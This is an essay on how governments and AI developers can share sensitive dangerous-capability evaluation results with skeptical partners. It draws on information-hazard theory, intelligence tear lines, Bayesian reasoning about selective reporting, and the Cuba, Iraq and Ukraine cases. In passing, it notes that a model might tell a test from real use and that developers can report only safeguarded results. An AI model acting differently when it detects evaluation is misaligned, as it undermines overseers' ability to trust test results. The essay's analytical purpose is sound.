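# Sharing sensitive evidence of dangerous AI capabilities with skeptical partners

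## Why secret evidence is hard to believe and risky to show

Governments and AI companies test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this work for their governments, and the large developers run their own tests. When a test finds a dangerous ability, whoever holds the result often needs others to act on it, such as an allied government, a regulator or a rival company with a similar model. They may doubt the warning, suspecting that the sender wants to slow a competitor, wants a bigger budget or has made a mistake. Showing them the evidence would settle much of the doubt, but the evidence may include instructions that an attacker could follow, the identity of an informant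 or a company's trade secrets.

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this bind a disclosure dilemma, and intelligence agencies faced it long before AI developers did. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Brundage describes the AI version, in which sharing the information that would prove to outsiders that a system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Brundage was writing about reassurance, but warnings face the same problem, often in a worse form, because the best proof that a model can produce something dangerous is the dangerous output itself.

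### What a test produces

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful. In 2026, for example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on multiple-choice virology questions with images, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts averaged 0.221 on the test, which is scored from 0 to 1, and the model scored 0.58.

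The record of such an exercise consists of the questions, the transcripts (everything the model wrote while answering), the score, and the company's judgment of what the score means. From this and other results, Anthropic judged that the model may have crossed the company's CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel ones.

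Judging how dangerous a model is from its test scores takes a lot of interpretation. On two longer tasks that required the model to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a test of designing DNA that slips past the screening of gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic doubts that even success on this test would mean a working virus. Biology experts who tried the model gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. One chemistry expert gave it 0. The virology score also depends on the surrounding software, and when Anthropic updated the test, two of its other models swapped places. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's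 decision that its next model stayed below the CB-2 threshold, but asked what higher number would have crossed it.

Most of the hazard sits in the questions and transcripts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, show how a developer can cut it out. Their mock question asks for a protocol to modify a pathogen, and they black out the pathogen, the trait, the gene and, in the sample answer, some 600 words of laboratory steps. A reader can still see what sort of laboratory the question assumes, what a good answer had to cover, and that the question sits at the 54th percentile of difficulty. (Some biosecurity researchers would go further and sort such details into tiers for vetted readers.)

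Other material would be of little use to a poisoner but would help a competitor a great deal, chiefly the prompts, software tools and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Testers also keep questions secret because later models may learn the answers in training if they reach the internet, and the test would then no longer measure their ability. Anthropic cites this risk in explaining why it trusts a test built on unpublished genetic sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Even so, a developer can nearly always publish the number of questions, the number of runs, the experts' score, the pass mark and whether the pass mark was fixed in advance.

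### Details, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, although they also do harm.

He distinguished several ways that information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The news that a fission bomb worked was valuable to a well-prepared physicist in 1945 because it removed the largest doubt about whether to try building one. An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has to search through a huge number of possible methods, and a public warning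 about one of them shortens the search.

Blacking out a protocol removes the data hazard but leaves the other two hazards in place. How much they matter depends on the finding. Developers have already published virology scores for many models, so another score reveals little. But the news that a new kind of attack on an encryption system exists might reveal much of the secret, because it shows other researchers where to look.

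Hiding an idea is also risky because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices the attempt can infer that the idea is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### How governments pass on secrets

Revealing a piece of intelligence is often harmful only because it shows how an agency learned it. Agencies use the term "sources and methods" for the people, devices and techniques they rely on to obtain secrets. Quoting a minister's phone call reveals that the line is tapped, and releasing an unusually sharp photograph reveals what the camera can do. Once the target knows, it cuts off the agency's access, and an informant may be killed.

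Declassification is an official decision to release all or part of a secret. It reveals the information to everyone, including the adversary, and nobody can undo it. To share more narrowly, American agencies use a tear line, the point in a secret report below which the text is written to be passed to people with lower clearance. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a policy from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires this text to give "the substance of a more highly classified or controlled report" without identifying sensitive sources or methods (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). A later ODNI directive, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), adds that agencies should write the text at the lowest classification that still protects those sources and methods.

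Under originator control, whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. The American marking for this is ORCON, which covers extracts as well as whole reports. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* governs its use. The rule reassures nervous suppliers but slows sharing. In a 2006 internal item, which The Intercept published in 2018 as *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels*, staff at the US National Security Agency reported that avoiding the marking had raised the dissemination of counterterrorism reports by 75 percent.

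All these devices protect the source but make the evidence somewhat harder to believe. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to describe their sources because the descriptions make the analysis more credible and let readers judge its quality. The text below a tear line omits much of that description, so an ally who reads it gets the conclusion but has to take most of the justification on trust.

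### How far a warning should move a skeptic

A reasonable, well-informed partner can still doubt a true warning. Suppose the partner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A test raises the alarm 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is harmless. Out of 100 such models, the test would flag 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31%.

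The same calculation is easier to extend when written as odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. Here the old odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so the new odds are 4 to 9.

| What the partner sees | Chance of seeing it if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is harmless | Belief in danger afterwards |
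|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm from one test | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| One alarm, the worst result of ten tests | almost 100% | 89% | 11% |
| Alarms from two independent testers | 64% | 4% | 64% |
| Two alarms, the second merely repeating the first | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Two alarms, with an even chance that the second repeats the first | 72% | 12% | 40% |

In the second row, the sender ran ten independent tests and showed only the worst result. Even a harmless model would produce something alarming 89% of the time, because the chance that all ten tests find nothing alarming is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The alarming result therefore carries hardly any information. Even a partner who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the sender picked the worst of ten would put the probability that the model is dangerous at about 15%.

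The number of tests run is one of those publishable facts, and reporting it repairs most of the damage. If the sender gives the full tally, the partner can multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by four for each alarm and divide them by four for each quiet test. Eight alarms in ten tests would raise the partner's estimate above 99%, while one alarm in ten would be strong evidence that the model is harmless. Real tallies prove less than this because real tests tend to share designs and therefore mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues include the number of runs among the 28 things they want reported, and disclosing it doesn't help an attacker.

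Companies in other industries have long reported evidence selectively. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured evidence about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They also note that an AI developer can make a model look safer by reporting only results obtained with its safeguards switched on. A government building a case for action is tempted to make the model look more dangerous instead, and a careful partner will discount its evidence too.

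The last three rows of the table depend on independent corroboration, which means support from a second party whose evidence does not come from the first party's source. Such corroboration is rarer than the number of published reports suggests. In September 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 does AI research. It relied primarily on material from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff), along with its own knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. In November METR (2026) published a summary on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic also had the chance to edit, and based its main finding partly on its own test and partly on what the company had told it.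 METR deserves credit for disclosing all this at the top of each page, so that readers can take it into account. Two reports of this kind are stronger evidence than one, but they support a figure well below the 64% that two independent reports would.

Making testing more independent is awkward because the tester has secrets too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outside evaluators tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company's filters blocked some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so some evaluators held back their private questions.

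### What silence gives away

A result in economics seems to make secrecy self-defeating. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom concluded that when a seller could prove a product's quality but chooses to say nothing, the buyer should assume the worst.

Suppose five developers have models with danger scores from 1 to 5. Each wants to look safe and can prove its score without giving anything up. The developer with a 1 publishes at once. The public then expects an average score of 3.5 from the rest, so the developer with a 2 gains by publishing. The remaining scores are now 3 to 5, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. This continues until only the most dangerous model is unreported, and everyone can tell which one it is. If the sender wants to alarm people instead, the order reverses. The holder of the strongest proof shows it first, so by this reasoning a government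 that claims to have proof it cannot show should have none worth showing.

That conclusion holds only if the audience can check whatever the sender discloses, knows that the sender has evidence, and knows which way the sender wants to sway it. Disclosure must also have no downside, which is never true of dangerous or secret material.

A small calculation, based loosely on Robert Verrecchia's 1983 work on disclosure costs, shows how quickly the result fails. Suppose the strength of a sender's evidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender's benefit equals the strength the audience believes it has. Showing the evidence reduces that benefit by *c*. If everyone below some strength *t* stays silent, the audience will credit a silent sender with the group's average, *t*/2. A sender at exactly *t* is indifferent between showing the evidence and staying silent when *t*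 − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. When *c* is 0.1, only the weakest fifth stay silent, so the audience can still infer from silence that the evidence is weak. When *c* is 0.5, nobody discloses anything, and the audience learns nothing from silence. The problem is worse for intelligence and weapons evidence, because exposing the strongest proof often does the most harm, so the silent group may include the best-informed senders.

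The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that an audience also cannot interpret silence when it does not know whether the sender has any evidence. Outsiders are in a similar position with AI models that companies have not released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considered why Anthropic had kept back a system known only as Model 2. The model might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or the company might worry that releasing it would speed up other developers, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

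A sender can at least show that it has withheld something. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an appendix titled only "redacted", and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. Readers then know that something is missing, though they cannot tell whether it would have worried them. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the missing details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then states in the published report that it has seen them. Brundage suggests something similar with neutral auditors. In both cases the skeptic still has to trust someone, but no longer has to trust the party with the most to gain. Brundage also favours rules that require every company to disclose the same things, so that none exposes itself alone.

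### The dispute over publishing

Some researchers think the field worries too much about disclosure. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre whose evaluation team later became METR, made the best-known case for openness. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued for publishing test tasks, results, discussions of what models do well and badly, and even some details of how to build agents, which are programs that let a model take many steps on its own.

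He expected the main benefit to be fewer surprises. Developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and even careful developers can fail, for example by assuming that a model cannot tell a test from real use. He thought governments respond more to demonstrated capabilities than to anything else short of a disaster. He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

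He weighed this against the risk that sharing would speed up AI progress. People who learn how good the models are may invest more, and better measurements may help researchers improve them. He thought this effect was small because the people pushing hardest already know what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Money spent now also uses up easy gains that would otherwise come later. If speeding up progress by one day now slows it by half a day later, and each later day is worth twice as much because researchers will have more powerful systems to study, the two effects cancel out. He estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms, and called the figure a wild guess.

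The best reply starts with the fact that Christiano was writing mainly about the danger that AI systems escape human control, and did not count the risk from readers who want to do harm. Bostrom's hazards should be counted too, and they make one of Christiano's own arguments a reason for caution about publishing. If published results mostly inform outsiders, then the outsiders who learn most include would-be attackers who had not realised what a model could do for them. A working recipe for a pathogen also stays public once it is published, whereas acceleration may partly reverse itself later.

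This reply is a strong argument against publishing biology transcripts but a weak one against publishing scores. Legislators learn almost nothing from the laboratory steps that an attacker needs, but they learn a good deal from hearing that a model more than doubled the experts' score. Bostrom himself accepts that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. He also observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, which gives outsiders good reason to be skeptical of the people who guard it. The disagreement is harder to settle when the news itself is hazardous and a defence will take months to build. An early announcement then helps both attackers and defenders, and whether it does more good than harm depends on which of them can act first.

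## Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 2003 before the UN Security Council

In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Forty years later Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, told the Council that Iraq was hiding biological and chemical weapons and trying to build a nuclear one, which turned out to be false. Both men used secret intelligence to persuade doubters, and both had to hold some of it back.

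### The photographs and the allies

On 14 October 1962, a high-altitude U-2 spy plane crossed Cuba in about six minutes and took 928 pictures, the best of which showed details about three feet across. By the next afternoon, US government photo interpreters were almost certain they had found long-range missiles. The fullest account of what happened to the pictures is *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972), by a CIA officer who carried a set of them to Paris.

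Kent admitted that the pictures proved little to an ordinary viewer. Someone with a bit of experience could recognise a Soviet fighter on a runway or the six-pointed star of an anti-aircraft site. At the missile sites, the same person saw some long cylinders, some trucks and what might have been a farmer's cleared field. Everyone except the photo interpreters had to trust that the cylinders were missiles, and even that the countryside was Cuban.

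President Kennedy sent envoys to brief his main allies a few hours before he was due to announce a naval blockade on the evening of 22 October. Each envoy brought a letter from Kennedy, as much of the speech as was ready, and a CIA officer with the photographs. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at the photographs for a few seconds and said that if the president was convinced, that was good enough for him. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, asked whether the missiles were "warm or cold" and promised to help. Hugh Gaitskell, the British opposition leader, had suspected Kennedy of passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive ones, but admitted after the briefing that he had been wrong.

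Charles de Gaulle accepted the American claim before he saw the photographs, but he then examined them with care. In a well-known story, he waved them away because the American president's word was enough for him. The source is Kennedy's envoy to Paris, the former Secretary of State Dean Acheson. In an oral history posted by the National Security Archive, Acheson recalled de Gaulle saying "Not now" and explaining that a great nation would not act on doubtful evidence. In the same account, de Gaulle asked for the pictures later in the meeting and went over them with a magnifying glass. Sherman Kent, one of the CIA men at the meeting, dictated his own memo within a week, now published as the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*. In it, de Gaulle points out the anti-aircraft sites on the map and calls one of the photographs remarkable. The French note of the conversation,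 the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), supports the order of events. De Gaulle first said that France could not object to a threatened country defending itself, and the CIA men came in afterwards. The remark about a great nation does not appear in the note and seems to rest on Acheson's word alone.

The Americans were candid with him about a gap in it. Kent told de Gaulle that they could not positively identify any nuclear warheads, though they thought it very likely that some were on the island. (Some were, as Soviet officials later confirmed.)

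People below the level of head of government saw less. The ambassadors on NATO's council got a prepared text and a map of the missiles' range, and asked no questions that suggested doubt. For the French press, Kent cut the place names, locations and numbers off the prints, and he was under orders to let reporters study them but not copy them. But in London his colleague Chester Cooper, who had permission to show pictures on television, decided on the spot to give the newspapers copies as well. The next morning Kent found one on the front page of his newspaper. A Paris daily had printed another that he had no authority even to show to French journalists.

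The leak seems to have done little harm, partly because the Soviet Union had known about the U-2 for years. Soviet radar had tracked the plane's first flights over the country in 1956, and Soviet forces had shot one down in 1960. American officials still guarded some details. Acheson remembered telling de Gaulle that the plane had flown at 65,000 feet, but when André Fontaine of *Le Monde* asked Kent about the altitude, Kent said it was secret.

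Fontaine had just written that American intelligence services sometimes make mistakes. Kent began by conceding that neither of them had the skill to tell whether the pictures showed Cuba. Fontaine said he was prepared to believe they did, because Fidel Castro had complained in a speech the day before about American planes over the island. The speech confirmed the flights but not the missiles.

### Stevenson's two sets of pictures

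Stevenson had a credibility problem of his own. On 15 April 1961, B-26 bombers attacked three Cuban airfields, and he told a UN committee that defectors from Castro's air force had flown them. As proof, he held up a photograph of one of the planes with Cuban markings. The CIA had painted on the markings to disguise the opening raid of its Bay of Pigs invasion. Stevenson knew about the operation only in general terms, and the State Department had given him the story. The next day he cabled Washington, greatly disturbed, to ask why nobody had warned him.

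The story was already losing credibility. Kenworthy (1961) reported in *U.S. Avoiding Questions On Cuba Bombing Details* that officials were avoiding questions, particularly about how an exile leader in New York had known of the raid in advance when the pilots had supposedly decided on it only days before.

On 25 October 1962, Stevenson showed the Security Council large prints on easels. One series showed the same area near San Cristóbal as empty countryside in late August and as a missile base under construction in October. According to *United Nations*, Time's report of the meeting, the Soviet ambassador Valerian Zorin brought up the pictures from the year before and said, "One who has lied once will not be believed a second time."

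According to Time, Stevenson replied that if the Soviet Union asked Cuba to admit a UN team, the United States would tell the team where to look. Castro never let inspectors in, but the offer still suggested that the pictures were real, because a government with faked pictures would have been foolish to make it. The 1961 episode gave Zorin his best retort and added to the doubts of British and French newspapers. It did no lasting damage because nobody had to rely on Stevenson's word. Allied leaders had already seen the evidence in private, and three days later Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

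### Powell's mobile laboratories

Powell spoke for about an hour and a half on 5 February 2003. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq ten weeks earlier. Hans Blix led the search for biological and chemical weapons, and Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), led the search for nuclear weapons. Powell told the Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources" (White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, 2003).

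Powell's most vivid claim was that Iraq made germ weapons in factories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. He cited four human sources, chiefly a chemical engineer who said he had supervised such a plant and had seen an accident there in 1998 that killed twelve technicians. Powell showed drawings of the trucks based on the sources' descriptions and said there were perhaps 18. The audience could check almost none of this, because the engineer was in hiding and mobile factories had no fixed address to inspect.

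The engineer, codenamed Curveball, was an asylum seeker in Germany. The American commission on the intelligence failure, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructed his case in 2005. German intelligence questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him without vetting him. The only American who met him before the war, a doctor on loan to the CIA, thought he had a hangover and worried that he was an alcoholic. In late 2002 a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. The doctor read a draft of Powell's speech the day before Powell gave it and objected in writing. According to a 2004 Senate Intelligence Committee report, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said. CIA director George Tenet, who sat behind Powell during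 the speech, later said that the warnings had never reached him.

The other three sources provided much weaker support than they seemed to. The DIA had labelled one of them, a defecting Iraqi major, a fabricator in May 2002, but it failed to withdraw his report, so analysts kept using it. The civil engineer had supplied a single report, which he contradicted after the war. The third source had provided one account, from the summer of 2002, while Curveball had provided a hundred.

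Because each of those hundred reports arrived as a separate document, they also seemed to come from more sources than they did. Silberman and Robb found that the president's daily briefings had a similar effect, because repeated items made a few sources look like many. Curveball's account also reached London. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that Britain had relied on reports from an allied service for its belief that Iraq had recently produced germ agents, and that these reports turned out to be seriously flawed. An outsider who heard the same warning from Washington and London could easily have counted it twice, even though a second warning from the same source added no evidence.

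After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no mobile germ factories. Investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, about when he claimed the project was starting. Troops found two suspicious trailers, which the CIA at first declared to be germ factories, but the Survey Group concluded that they made hydrogen for weather balloons. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

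### Tubes, calls and satellite images

The aluminium tubes were a different kind of evidence, because the United States had some of them. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers, and experts disagreed about whether it wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, or for artillery rockets. Powell acknowledged the disagreement, telling the Council that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" said they were for rockets. He did not say that the other experts included those at the US Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, or that his own department's intelligence bureau agreed with them.

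Powell then argued that the tubes met a far stricter standard than comparable American rockets required. According to the Senate committee, his intelligence bureau had warned him before the speech that this was wrong, since an American 70-millimetre rocket used the same alloy with similar tolerances. The Council did not have to rely on either side's claims, because the IAEA was examining the tubes and Iraq's rocket programme. On 27 January, ElBaradei had told members that the tubes were not directly suitable for centrifuges. The Survey Group later agreed that they were for rockets.

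Powell also played recordings of Iraqi officers. Arabic speakers in the chamber could follow the words, but nobody could confirm who was talking or what they were talking about. He also overstated what was said in at least one of the conversations. He quoted headquarters as ordering an officer "to clean out all of the areas" and make sure nothing was there. The journalist Gilbert Cranberg pointed out in 2003 that, in the State Department's own translation, the order was only to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas.

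In another recording, a commander told a colleague to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Powell took this as proof that Iraq had them. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), a study for the US military by Kevin Woods and colleagues, drew on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi leaders. It concluded instead that the regime was by then trying to comply with the UN and was removing leftover references that might look suspicious. The call was genuine, but it could have happened whether Iraq was hiding nerve agents or was mostly complying and afraid of looking guilty.

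The satellite images had the same weakness. Powell admitted that they were hard for the average person to interpret, and "hard for me". At a munitions depot called Taji, he identified a truck as a decontamination vehicle and called it a sure sign of chemical weapons. In a later picture, the trucks were gone and UN inspectors were arriving. His intelligence bureau had objected that such vehicles were water trucks, a normal fire precaution when soldiers move explosives.

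Powell also said that satellite images had shown "house cleaning" at close to 30 sites just before inspections resumed. He didn't say how often trucks visited such sites in an ordinary month. The omission mattered because Silberman and Robb found that analysts of Iraq's chemical programme had made a related mistake. American satellites had begun to photograph suspect sites more often, and the analysts took the extra activity they saw as a sign that Iraq was doing more. The Survey Group found some old, abandoned chemical shells but no stockpile, and judged that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its chemical weapons in 1991.

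### The inspectors' answers

Blix responded on 14 February that the two pictures of Taji were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. His teams had by then made more than 400 unannounced inspections and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. On 7 March he added that inspectors looking for mobile factories had found food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment. He still complained that Iraq had failed to account for old weapons, and he did not declare it innocent.

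ElBaradei went further the same day, reporting that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. He also addressed President Bush's claim that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa, which Bush had made a week before Powell's presentation and Powell had left out. The IAEA had asked for the evidence and received copies of letters about a sale by Niger. One carried the signature of a foreign minister who had been out of office for more than ten years. ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were not authentic.

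The United States had held copies of these letters since October 2002. An analyst at the State Department suspected a forgery almost immediately, but the CIA did not examine its copies closely for months. The IAEA's staff spotted the worst errors within hours, partly by searching the internet. Butler's review still defended the British version of the claim. According to the review, that version came from other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and Britain had not seen the forgeries when it first made the claim. That intelligence remains secret, so readers have to trust Butler about it.

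### How the doubts dropped out

Powell threw out an early draft from the White House and spent several days at the CIA going through the material. His intelligence bureau marked 38 items as weak or unsubstantiated, and his team removed or changed 28 of them. But analysts had dropped much of the uncertainty before any draft reached him. The Senate committee described a habit it called layering, in which analysts based new judgments on earlier ones without carrying forward the earlier uncertainty. They had at first inferred that Iraq could be making germ weapons, but the main intelligence estimate in October 2002 stated that it was.

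According to the committee, editors removed still more from the public version of that estimate, including phrases such as "we judge" and the names of the agencies that disagreed. Butler found that the British government's dossier of September 2002 also omitted warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Powell's speech came at the end of this process, and "we know" is one of its most common phrases.

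Powell's speech convinced people of less than he wanted. In *Powell's U.N. Speech*, a supportive analysis from the Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2003) conceded that the speech contained no "smoking gun" but thought it had proved that Iraq was not cooperating. In *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, Cirincione (2003) agreed that Iraq was deceiving but noted that most governments had heard no new evidence of an urgent danger. Iraq's ambassador, Aldouri (2003), complained that he had been given seven minutes to answer a 90-minute presentation. He was right that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but few would have believed him even with more time.

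In March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution because they lacked the votes, and they invaded Iraq. European officials still remembered this when the United States warned in 2022 that Russia was about to attack Ukraine.

### Whether Cuba was simply easier

The two cases differed in what would have counted against the claim. Another U-2 flight over San Cristóbal could have found an empty field, and the flights went on daily. In 2003 an empty site counted as further evidence of guilt, so inspecting it could not test the claim. Powell warned that inspectors could look all they wanted and "they will find nothing", and he cited the clean bunkers at Taji as a sign of a tip-off. Analysts had treated Curveball's account the same way. When satellite images showed a wall where he said the trucks drove in and out, they wondered whether Iraq had put it up to fool the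 satellites.

The two administrations also asked for different things. Kennedy wanted allies to accept a blockade that he could tighten or lift. De Gaulle could support that at little risk to France, even if he privately had doubts. Powell was seeking support for an invasion, and a cautious government would reasonably want better proof before agreeing to one.

This account may overstate the role of diplomacy. Cuba was easier partly because a missile is 70 feet long and sits in the open, while anthrax fits in a truck. Photo interpreters in 1962 could see the weapon itself, and Acheson recalled showing de Gaulle pictures of the same missiles in a May Day parade for comparison. The interpreters studying Iraq saw trucks and had to guess what was inside.

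Still, some of the most important evidence against Iraq didn't depend on photographs. Investigators could measure the tubes, read the letters and, with German consent, question Curveball. The IAEA needed only hours to see that the letters were false and a few weeks to reject the centrifuge theory. The difficulty of photographing germ weapons explains why Washington relied on weak evidence, but not why so few people tested it before Powell used it. Evidence about AI models is more like the tubes than the missiles. A satellite can't photograph a model's ability to design a pathogen, but a second laboratory can repeat the test if the developer gives it access.

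## The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

In the autumn of 2021, nearly four months before the invasion, American and British officials began telling their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. From December, they published some of the intelligence behind the warning. Even so, French military intelligence accepted the warning only on the evening before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and Ukraine's president doubted it almost until the attack began.

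### The closed briefings

In April 2021 Russia moved large numbers of troops to the Ukrainian border and then sent most of them home. The Intercept (2022) reported that US intelligence noticed some soldiers and equipment had stayed behind, which would make a later mobilisation quicker. In July Vladimir Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one nation. By early November about 90,000 Russian troops were near the border again, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022).

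*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reconstructs what Washington did next, largely from interviews that officials gave to journalists. In mid-October, advisers briefed President Biden using intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. They expected Russia to attack on several fronts in winter, take Kyiv within days and replace President Volodymyr Zelensky with a friendly government. Some of Biden's staff thought Russia was only trying to intimidate Ukraine. According to the military communications association AFCEA, deputy national security adviser Jon Finer later said that many people in the administration who read the intelligence had at first doubted that Putin could really intend a war.

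At the end of October, Biden described some of the intelligence to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at a summit in Rome. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. *A war foretold*, *The Guardian*'s February 2026 reconstruction based on more than 100 interviews, reports that the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, sent memos to Kyiv at about the same time. NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming* summarises the reconstruction.

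CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow in early November with a partly declassified version of the October briefing. Putin was isolating in Sochi because of the pandemic, so Burns spoke to him by telephone from the Kremlin and described the consequences Russia would face if it invaded. According to Jones, Burns came home believing that Putin had already made up his mind. But Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, recalled in her speech *DNI Haines Receives NATO's Women for Peace and Security Award* (2024) that when she first briefed NATO's council that month, her agencies did not think Putin had decided.

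The United States shared more intelligence with the partners it trusted most. It gave sensitive intelligence to the other members of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and to Ukraine, according to an Associated Press report carried by NBC Bay Area. NATO's 30 ambassadors heard a version that Haines's staff had downgraded for the meeting. The ambassadors from Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states agreed with Haines. French and German officials asked why Russia would invade, and pointed out that the troops on the border were too few to occupy the country. Others thought Russia was holding an exercise, as it claimed, or making a threat. Some worried that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

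After another month of briefings, the two camps agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right, though each kept its own view of the intelligence. In December, France and Germany stopped blocking NATO's crisis planning.

### What Washington published, and who cleared it

On 3 December *The Washington Post* reported that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. White House staff had given the newspaper a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) explained that they looked for commercial satellite images of the same build-ups that American spy satellites had photographed. Kennedy's envoys had no such substitute for their U-2 prints in 1962. The commercial images let the public see the troops without learning how sharp the government's own cameras were.

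Jones gives the dates of the main releases that followed, and outsiders could check some of the claims far better than others.

| Date | What American officials made public | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | A plan to attack in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops | Where the troops were, but not the plan |
| 14 January 2022 | Russia had sent operatives to eastern Ukraine to stage a fake attack on its own side | Almost nothing |
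| 20 January | Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials to run the country under occupation, with four people named | Who the four were, but not what Moscow had told them |
| 28 January | Russia was building field hospitals and stockpiling blood near the border | The buildings, but not the blood |
| 3 February | Russia planned to film a fake atrocity with actors and corpses | Nothing, unless the film appeared |
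| 16 February | Russia had added perhaps 7,000 troops while claiming to withdraw | Where the troops were |

Biden decided to start declassifying intelligence. According to Calabresi, each release then began with a White House staff member who wanted to use a particular piece of intelligence. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had to approve the attempt, which he did about two-thirds of the time. Intelligence officials at the National Security Council then removed clues to the source and sent the text to ODNI, where an office of fewer than ten people agreed on the wording with the agency that had produced the intelligence. Sensitive requests went up to Burns or another agency head. Sullivan said the intelligence professionals had the final say, so in effect the agencies that supplied the intelligence could still block its release.

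In the autumn of 2021, officials mostly requested the release of intelligence by classified email. ODNI later introduced a form that recorded who wanted the material, the proposed wording, where the intelligence came from and why it should be released. White House staff also learned to request single facts, maps or graphics instead of whole reports. Requests usually took weeks. But on the evening of 22 February, officials learned that the invasion was about to start while Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was in the State Department building. Brett Holmgren, the department's intelligence chief, got a warning cleared for Kuleba in 15 minutes.

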